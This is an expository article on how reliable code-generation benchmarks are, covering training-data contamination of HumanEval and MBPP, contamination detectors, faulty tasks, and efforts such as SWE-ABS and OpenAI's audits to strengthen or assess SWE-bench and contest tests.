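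Some copies of MBPP's problems may be older than the benchmark, because the crowd workers who wrote it could use the internet. *MHPP* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a web search found close matches for 65.4% of the questions in MBPP's test set. Many appeared on open websites such as GeeksforGeeks, which publishes programming tutorials. Deleting every copy of MBPP from the training data would still leave those pages in. However, a match doesn't prove that any particular model trained on the page.

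Benchmark tasks can also get into training data through synthetic data, meaning examples that another model wrote. *ReMaRL* (2026) reports a near-duplicate of HumanEval task 117 in a version of KodCode, a set of coding problems for reinforcement learning. The project set aside 156 problems as a precaution, but many were uncertain matches or common beginner exercises, so 156 isn't a count of leaks. The released training code for another method, GDPO, keeps any problem with at least three assertions, so it would keep the near-duplicate, which has six.

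### Matching text, structure and meaning

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for the benchmarks' reference solutions in two public training collections, the Pile and the Stack. They first compared the text by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one program into the other. They then used Dolos, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names, to compare the structure of the 500 closest matches for each task with the reference solution. They counted a task as "seen" if either comparison gave a perfect score of 100.

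| Benchmark | Seen in the Pile | Seen in the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 164 tasks | 20 (12.2%) | 31 (18.9%) |
| MBPP, 500 test tasks | 18 (3.6%) | 104 (20.8%) |

The Stack's developers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by matching strings. Comparing text and comparing program structure each find copies that the other misses. One near-copy of an MBPP solution scored 91 for text similarity but 0 for structural similarity because most of it was commented out. Structural comparison also gave a perfect score to a program that counts the values at or below zero, although the MBPP solution it was compared with counts the values at or above zero.

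Neither method reliably finds a task that someone has rephrased and solved in another way. In *TRACER*, Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) compared four detectors on 540 pairs, each with a benchmark task and a training example. They had labeled 265 of the pairs as overlapping. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that overlap, and recall is the share of overlapping pairs that the detector flags.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
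|---|---|---|
| Text search | 57% | 58% |
| Text and program structure, adapted from Riddell and colleagues | 76% | 57% |
| LLM Decontaminator, which asks a language model about each pair | 100% | 17% |
| TRACER | 93% | 91% |

TRACER rewrites all task descriptions in one format, discards pairs with little similarity, and has a language model classify the rest. Its lead depends partly on a broad definition of overlap. Of the 265 pairs counted as overlapping, only 29 describe the same task, 108 are minor variants, and 128 are different tasks that share a method. LLM Decontaminator was built to find rephrased copies, so its low recall here doesn't mean it misses 83% of such copies. The 540 pairs came from a pool of similar-looking candidates, so they don't give a contamination rate for HumanEval or MBPP.

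In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, including all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Every MBPP task had at least one "semantic duplicate", which they define as a training example that states the same task or a more general one, or supplies the idea needed to solve it. Standard filters, all applied together, removed only 0.57% of the duplicate pairs they found for MBPP.

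The 100% figure may be too high because a language model judged the pairs, and in a check against human labels it wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, a task with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would still get at least one false match 99.7% of the time, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. They also estimate that 40% of the closest MBPP matches are real duplicates, far more than such errors could produce, so widespread overlap seems likely even if the exact figure is below 100%. One of their examples is a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of Python code will contain whether or not anyone copied MBPP.

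### Scores on seen and unseen tasks

Riddell and colleagues found that StarCoderBase-15.5B, an open model trained on the Stack, did much better on the 104 MBPP tasks it had seen. To check whether those tasks were just easier, the researchers also looked at CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on the Pile. Only two of the 104 tasks have a perfect match in the Pile.

| Model | 104 MBPP tasks seen in the Stack | Other 396 tasks |
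|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | 11.5% | about 22% |

CodeGen-NL did worse on the 104 tasks than on the rest, which suggests the 104 aren't easier. The same check isn't possible for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 tasks seen in the Pile were also seen in the Stack. On HumanEval, StarCoderBase scored 64.5% on seen tasks and 22.6% on unseen ones, but an unknown part of that gap could exist because the seen tasks are easier.

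Even for MBPP, the comparison doesn't isolate memorization. CodeGen-NL was a weak model that solved only 12 of the 104 tasks, and a task can be hard for one model and easy for another. When a program appears word for word in the Stack, many similar programs probably appear there too. StarCoderBase may have learned to write that kind of function from all of them, without memorizing the answer.

A random split avoids the problem of one group of tasks being easier than the other. Spiesberger and colleagues randomly divided about 420 MBPP tasks into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies of the tasks or rewritten versions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for training. They tested the fine-tuned model on the original tasks from both halves, and on HumanEval as a control.

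| Training examples | Seen half of MBPP | Unseen half of MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar examples that aren't duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen half and by 2.4 on the unseen half. The gap between the halves is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Because the tasks were split at random, this is better evidence that exposure to a task raises the score on that task than the StarCoderBase comparison is.

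The rewritten versions, however, helped about equally on both halves of MBPP and raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points. That looks more like the result of practice in writing short Python functions than of leaked answers. With MuSR, a logic benchmark, the same kind of training raised scores on MuSR but not on a related benchmark, although Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related one. The MBPP experiment also started from a model whose training data already contained duplicates of the tasks, so the "unseen" tasks were unseen only during fine-tuning.

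Researchers can also look for contamination by writing new tasks. Matton and colleagues at Cohere, an AI company, created a benchmark of 161 tasks called LBPP. Mistral Large had the highest HumanEval score in their comparison, 92%, two points ahead of GPT-4o, but it scored 50% on LBPP, where GPT-4o scored 63%. Mistral Large may have been overfitted to HumanEval. But LBPP is also harder by design, because its writers kept only problems that a strong model couldn't solve, so the difference could instead reflect how well each model handles hard problems.

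A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative because it changes one model's training. Adding evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset that contains many equivalents of HumanEval tasks, to the fine-tuning of Cohere's Command R raised its HumanEval score by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but didn't change its LBPP score. This shows that a better HumanEval score need not mean better code elsewhere, but it doesn't prove leakage, because practice on easy tasks might not help with hard ones.

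### When a few faulty tasks decide the order

When Jadhav and colleagues varied the prompts for HumanEval+, o3-mini's best score was 91.5% and GPT-4.1's was 90.9%, a difference of one task. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 89.6% and o3-mini 59.8%, a difference of 49 tasks. A change of prompt can matter just as much for newer models with similar scores.

Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 scores 92.7% on HumanEval+, failing 12 tasks. In Eval-Arena's comparison, no model solved seven of the HumanEval+ tasks. If all seven were faulty, a model that followed the descriptions could score at most 95.7%, and most of Kolibri-1's errors might come from faulty tasks. On MBPP+, where no model solved 36 of the 378 tasks, the same assumption gives a limit of 90.5%. Some of these unsolved tasks are probably hard rather than faulty, so the real limits should be higher.

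Dai and colleagues attributed 18.82% of GPT-4's errors on the original MBPP to the benchmark. Unclear descriptions accounted for 10.59 points, and missing conditions or wrong tests for 8.23. The percentages fit 16 errors out of 85. If a better model still failed those 16 tasks but made half as many other errors, the benchmark would account for about 32% of its errors. The share of errors caused by faulty tasks therefore grows as models improve. These figures don't apply directly to MBPP+, because EvalPlus removed many broken tasks.

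One of the unclear tasks asks for a function "to find sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". GPT-4 wrote a function that returns the sequences. The tests expect the text "Found a match!" or "Not matched!", which the description doesn't mention.

*One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same underscore task as an example. The paper introduces MBUPP, a version of MBPP with clearer descriptions and several sets of assertions per task. A function can pass the underscore task by returning True or False, by filtering a list, or by extracting the sequence. Models see only the description, and the scoring program accepts any function name. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved at least once in 25 attempts.

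| Version | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Original descriptions and assertions | 62.88% |
| Clearer descriptions only | 65.88% |
| Several sets of assertions only | 78.54% |
| Both (MBUPP) | 88.20% |

Many apparent failures on MBPP without its tests are thus different choices of input or output format. Ordinary MBPP and MBPP+ prompts include at least one assertion, which settles many of these choices, so fewer solutions fail for this reason. Uniyal and colleagues also suggest that contamination makes MBPP scores unreliable, but their results don't measure it. If GPT-4o had relied on memorized wording, new descriptions should have lowered its score, but the score rose slightly, perhaps because the clearer wording outweighed any such loss.

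A faulty task can reward contamination. The reference solution to MBPP task 590 contains an unexplained constant, so a model that has memorized the solution passes, while one that follows the description fails. A perfect score on a benchmark with such tasks would be a reason to suspect memorization.

### New tasks for models that had caught up on HumanEval

Dai and colleagues wrote 210 harder problems for their own benchmark, MHPP, short for Mostly Hard Python Problems. It has 30 problems for each of seven difficulties:

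- irrelevant detail in the description
- newly defined terms or rules
- problems with a short, clever solution
- unstated common sense
- edge cases
- instructions with many steps
- knowledge of Python and its libraries

GPT-4o scored 91.0% on HumanEval but 51.1% on MHPP. Two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V2.5, scored close to GPT-4o on HumanEval, but with one deterministic answer per task they trailed it by more than 11 points on MHPP. HumanEval had become too easy to show that difference. Contamination of HumanEval could also explain some of the difference, since the MHPP problems were new, and the two explanations are hard to separate. To limit future leaks, Dai and colleagues keep MHPP's tests and solutions private and return only the results. LiveCodeBench instead keeps adding recent problems.

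### Where HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are still useful

Amrollahi and colleagues noted that release notes for frontier models now largely omit HumanEval, but developers of smaller models still use the extended versions. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026), for instance, reports HumanEval+ and MBPP+ scores for base models, but it calls HumanEval and MBPP saturated and adds MHPP to distinguish between strong models.

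Small models still differ widely. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 34.1% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.3% | 65.9% |
| OpenCoder | 78.0% | 71.2% |

CodeLlama is the weakest, trailing by at least 59 tasks on HumanEval+. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder differ by two tasks on HumanEval+ and by one on MBPP+, where their order reverses, so neither benchmark separates them.

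Such comparisons need a single scoring setup. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored several small models and usually came within about two points of their developers' figures, but two scores were about 13 points lower. One was Dream-Coder-7B's MBPP score, which was 62.4% instead of the developers' 75.9%. In the new setup, the model scored higher on MBPP+ (65.1%) than on MBPP. Extra tests can't raise a score on the same answers, so the MBPP and MBPP+ scores must come from different tasks, prompts or answers, and the difference between them wouldn't measure the effect of the tests.

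The benchmarks can also show whether a training method helps. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reserves them for testing. Comparing two versions of the same starting model is safer than comparing unrelated models, because both versions inherit the same contamination. But the new training data can add more, even if it excludes the benchmark files, because it may contain rewritten copies of the problems. Each new training set therefore needs its own check, as the KodCode near-duplicate shows.

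## Stronger tests on later code benchmarks

In SWE-bench, a model receives the code of a real software project and a user's report of a problem (an issue), and must write a change that fixes it (a patch). A patch counts as correct if it passes both the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix and the older tests that check that nothing else broke.

The developers wrote those tests to check one fix they already had, so they had no reason to consider which other fixes might be right or wrong. As a result, the tests can miss faults in a model's patch, as HumanEval's base tests did, but they can also require details that only the developers' fix has. Researchers have found many cases of both problems.

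### How SWE-ABS looks for untested behavior

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that experts had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. They then collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it read files and run commands. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%). On HumanEval+, the extra tests rejected 13% of the passing answers from 2023 models.

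One of the rejected patches was for Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. Because the button creates a record, it should depend on permission to add records, but it appeared only for users with permission to change them. The agent's patch required both permissions. It passed the original tests because they didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

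SWE-ABS produces its tests in five steps, with GPT-5 doing most of the writing:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the developers' fix and their tests, and writes further tests.
2. It looks for tests that depend on incidental details of the fix and loosens them. One test for the astronomy library Astropy required the exact text of an error message. The revised test only checks for a few key words and the relevant column names.
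3. A program traces which lines influence the changed lines or depend on them, within the same function or class. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that the existing tests don't execute.
4. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants of the developers' fix, which should pass the original tests but contain a subtle fault. Three language-model judgments decide by majority whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the fix.
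5. If a faulty mutant passes, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that rejected it.

One useful mutant comes from Astropy, which reads a type of data file in which "NO" marks a missing value. The fix was supposed to accept any capitalization, but the mutant accepted only "NO" and "no", the two forms in the existing tests. A test file containing "No" would expose it.

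The last step uses mutants to look for false rejection as well as false acceptance, which EvalPlus did not do. This step depends on correct labels, which seem reliable, since a human check of 100 mutants matched the models' labels on 98.

The table shows how much each stage contributed. A task counts as strengthened if the new tests reject at least one patch that had passed.

| Tests | Tasks strengthened, out of 500 | Average drop in score |
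|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's initial tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for unexecuted lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests based on mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Simply asking GPT-5 for more tests produced most of the effect. Executing more lines added little, as with the reduced versions of HumanEval+, while the mutants added 53 tasks. The procedure cost about $2.50 per task, so expense is no longer much of a reason to leave a benchmark with weak tests.

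### How many of the rejected patches are wrong

A patch that fails a new test may be correct if the test requires more than the issue does. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests that still required details of the developers' fix. In one of these tasks, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to print certain data. The developers' fix also shortened the printed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required this limit, although the issue didn't mention one.

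The team corrected these tests by hand, and the 19.78% figure comes from the corrected version. If the 53 tasks keep their original tests, the number of rejected patches falls from 2,184 to 1,683, which lowers the rate to 15.2%. Nearly a quarter of the rejections thus come from about a tenth of the tasks, the ones where the automatic method had already failed once. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

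Two members of the team also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. Forty-seven had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem. The rest had wrong data types, mistakes at boundaries or other errors. Every patch received an error type, which suggests that few were correct. However, the two were looking for the cause of each failure and may not have asked whether the test was fair.

The paper's main example shows how debatable this can be. Another Django task was to change how the program passes a database password to a separate tool. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed the original tests, which only used text passwords. They fail the new test, which uses a number as the password. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't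 text, so I would hesitate to call all 25 patches wrong.

Reading the patches gives a similar estimate to running more tests. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared patches from an early GPT-4 agent with the developers' fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, it judged 25 of 112 passing patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete. On the full SWE-bench of 2,294 tasks, it attributed 78 of 251 passes (31%) to weak tests. Nine of those 78 changed different files or functions from the developers' fix, which doesn't by itself make a patch wrong.

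The paper reports that the agent's score on the full benchmark falls from 12.47% to 3.97%, but weak tests explain only part of the drop. Another 82 patches lost credit because the issue or its comments already contained the solution. The paper also gives a corrected score of 5.49%. The difference seems to come from 35 patches that the leaderboard counted as solved, although their records didn't confirm that every test had passed. The 251 confirmed passes give a score of 10.9%, and removing only those attributed to weak tests would lower it to 7.5%.

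SWE-Bench+ is a new collection of issues, rather than SWE-bench with more tests as its name suggests. The issues are more recent, and were chosen so that models were less likely to have seen them and so that the text didn't give away the solution.

UTBoost (2025), an earlier project that shares researchers with SWE-ABS, also used a language model to write additional tests. According to Yu and colleagues, it strengthened only 10 of the 500 Verified tasks and rejected 105 of the 11,041 patches. Added tests can therefore miss most of the faults that exist.

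### Lower scores and a different order

The stronger tests lowered the scores of all 30 agents. The table shows the two agents that originally ranked highest and three agents whose rank changed considerably, with the number of tasks solved in brackets.

| Agent | Original tests | Stronger tests | Share of passing patches lost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% (394) | 62.2% (311) | 21% | 1 → 5 |
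| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% (387) | 65.4% (327) | 16% | 2 → 1 |
| TRAE, June 2025 version | 75.2% (376) | 58.0% (290) | 23% | 7 → 18 |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% (375) | 64.2% (321) | 14% | 8 → 2 |
| Bloop | 71.2% (356) | 59.6% (298) | 16% | 25 → 14 |

All 30 agents changed rank, but small changes in score could alter the ranking. The original scores spanned only 42 tasks, so neighboring agents were less than two tasks apart on average. UTBoost's tests lowered the average score by only 0.7 points and still changed the ranks of 24 agents.

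Spearman's correlation is a better measure, and is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between the rankings under the original and new tests is 0.98 for UTBoost and 0.82 for SWE-ABS. The stronger tests changed the order, but agents near the top mostly stayed in the upper half.

It's also unclear whether the new leader, live-SWE-agent, is better than the old one, TRAE. By McNemar's test, live-SWE-agent's 16-task lead is significant only if at most 66 tasks were solved by exactly one of the two agents. For TRAE's original seven-task lead to be significant, there could have been at most 12 such tasks. Establishing the order at the top of either ranking would require the results for each task.

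Yu and colleagues also rescored a second leaderboard, which compares 29 models that work only through a command line. Their original scores range from 8.0% to 74.4%. No model moved more than three places, and the correlation between the original and new rankings is 0.99, computed from the published ranks. On HumanEval, too, the extra tests mostly reversed the order of models whose scores were already close.

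Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, requires larger code changes and covers several programming languages. The best agent at the time solved only 45.89% of its tasks. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 97 of the 150 Pro tasks they sampled (65%), and the average score on the sample fell by 16.5 points. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, and a task that no agent passes has no accepted patch for a new test to reject. The higher share of strengthened tasks therefore doesn't show that Pro's tests are worse.

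### OpenAI's audits of tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Whereas SWE-ABS starts from patches that passed, OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks.

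| Main fault | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the developers' own fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behavior that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task for the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. This name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test can run. MBPP's much smaller programs have the same naming problem. In a task for the mathematics library SymPy, the developers fixed three problems in one function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

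The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved those reliably.

The audit's selection method also determined which kind of fault it could find. If a task's weak tests had accepted wrong patches from o3 every time, the task would have counted as solved and been left out. SWE-ABS has the reverse limitation because it covers only patches that passed. Neither study therefore gives a corrected score. Suppose 83 of TRAE's 394 passes were wrong, as the stronger tests suggest, but unfair tests also rejected its correct patches for 41 other tasks. Its true score would then be 352 out of 500, or 70.4%, about halfway between its original score and its score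 on the stronger tests.

As with MBPP task 590, faulty tests give an advantage to models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the Django version that introduced it. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks.

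OpenAI ran these audits itself, and it has an interest in which benchmarks people use because they are used to rank its models. But it was also reporting faults in its own work, since it had created SWE-bench Verified, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 candidate tasks. It stopped publishing Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation because it estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task and a researcher make the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers judged each flagged task, which gave 249 (34.1%).

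Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would miss faults in the other 445. Without unflagged tasks mixed in, the reviews also can't show how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken.

OpenAI's categories of "broken" tasks include those with overly strict tests, descriptions that omit or contradict what the tests require, and tests so weak that incomplete patches pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose weak tests as the problem more often than any other, while the agent-based review put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures are far below the 65% of sampled tasks that SWE-ABS strengthened, but OpenAI was looking for tasks with serious faults, whereas SWE-ABS counts a task if its new tests reject even one agent's patch.

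Models can still pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best score on Pro rose to 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, it passed at least 105. Weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements and memorized fixes could all contribute, but the score alone can't show how much each did.

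### Checking contest solutions with an outside judge

Programming contests usually define the correct output more precisely than issues do. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent contest problems so that researchers can test models on problems published after the models' training data was collected. Contest websites also have judges that run each submitted program against the site's full set of tests. Researchers can use these judges to check whether a benchmark's tests are too weak, without writing new tests.

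*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measured how well models repair programs with deliberately added bugs, using tasks from LiveCodeBench and two other collections. The full judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site, accepted 212 of 216 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The false acceptance rate was therefore 1.85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 5%.

That is much lower than the 15% to 20% for SWE-bench Verified, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The debugging models started from programs that were correct except for the added bugs, so they had fewer chances to make new mistakes than a model writing a program from scratch. The benchmark also kept only bugs that its tests could detect, which favors tasks with good tests. LeetCode's judge is itself a set of tests, so a program that passes it could still be wrong.

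Like HumanEval+, LiveCodeBench can accept slow programs, including some that a programming contest would reject for exceeding its time limit. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, found that LiveCodeBench's tests mostly use small inputs. When they reduced the time limit from 10 seconds to 1, the score of one Qwen model fell only from 44.2% to 40.1%.

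### What added tests do to correct solutions

Chambon and colleagues wanted to train models to write faster code, so they needed tests that reliably separate correct programs from incorrect ones. They started from DeepMind's CodeContests, which contains correct and incorrect programs that people submitted. When they added tests, they could therefore measure how often the tests rejected correct programs and how often they accepted incorrect ones.

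A language model wrote programs that generate new inputs. The expected outputs came from human solutions that agreed with one another, which is safer than relying on a single reference solution. This procedure produced tests for 257 of 300 randomly sampled problems, and the table shows the average results for those 257.

| Share that passes every test | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
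| Incorrect solutions | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Solutions labeled correct | 99.99% | 89.98% |

These figures come from before the team removed any bad tests. Since extra tests can only turn passes into failures, the number of wrong solutions that passed fell on 120 problems and rose on none. But on 134 problems, fewer correct solutions passed too. (On two problems slightly more passed, because of random variation in running times.)

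Without filtering, the added tests could make a benchmark more accurate for weak models but less accurate for strong ones. If a model's programs behaved like these human ones, the new tests would correct the verdict on about 6% of its wrong programs but make it wrong on 10% of its right ones. This would reduce the total number of wrong verdicts for a model that is right less than about 38% of the time, and increase it for a model that is right more often.

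That calculation counts every lost solution as correct, but some were wrong. Four problems the team examined by hand show the range of explanations for the losses.

| Problem | Incorrect solutions passing | "Correct" solutions passing | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.9% → 0% | 100% → 98.3% | Three solutions labeled correct had bugs |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.7% | The new tests found real bugs in solutions labeled correct |
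| 97 | 27.6% → 0% | 100% → 48.0% | A new input broke the problem's rules |
| 67 | 5.3% → 0% | 100% → 11.8% | The new inputs were so large that correct programs ran out of time |

The tests for problems 97 and 67 would seem as successful as those for problem 103 if we looked only at the incorrect solutions.

Chambon and colleagues use the pattern of failures to tell bad tests from buggy solutions. If several different tests reject the same few solutions, those solutions are probably faulty. The test is more likely to be at fault when it alone rejects many solutions that pass everything else. It may break the problem's rules, take too long, or have more than one acceptable answer.

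They remove an added test if more than 20% of the correct solutions time out on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a different output. They remove the worst tests first and cap the number removed. If the remaining tests still reject more than 25% of a problem's correct solutions or accept more than 5% of the incorrect ones, they discard the problem. This stage reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061.

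The team used its judgment to set the thresholds, based on manual inspection. The filter would treat a test for a subtle edge case as a bad test if half of all programmers overlooked that case, and so would remove the kind of test that HumanEval+ was built to add.

CodeContests had no such filter. DeepMind generated extra tests by altering existing inputs, and its manual check found far fewer wrong solutions among those that passed. But Chambon and colleagues cite a later analysis, *CodeContests+* (2025), which found that only 67.1% of the altered inputs satisfied the problems' rules. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected nearly all correct submissions. DeepMind's check examined only programs that had passed, so it could not have revealed these rejections.

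Applying the rule requires many solutions known to be correct. Contest problems have them, but a SWE-bench task has only one fix from the developers, and a HumanEval task has one reference solution. The equivalent mutants in SWE-ABS are a partial substitute, but each task has at most two mutants, and many of those are faulty by design. For HumanEval+ and MBPP+, researchers could instead use answers from many different models. Nobody knows for certain which of these answers are correct, but an added test that rejects almost all of them would be worth reviewing. An obvious place to start is the MBPP+ tasks where some models pass the base tests but none pass the extended ones.
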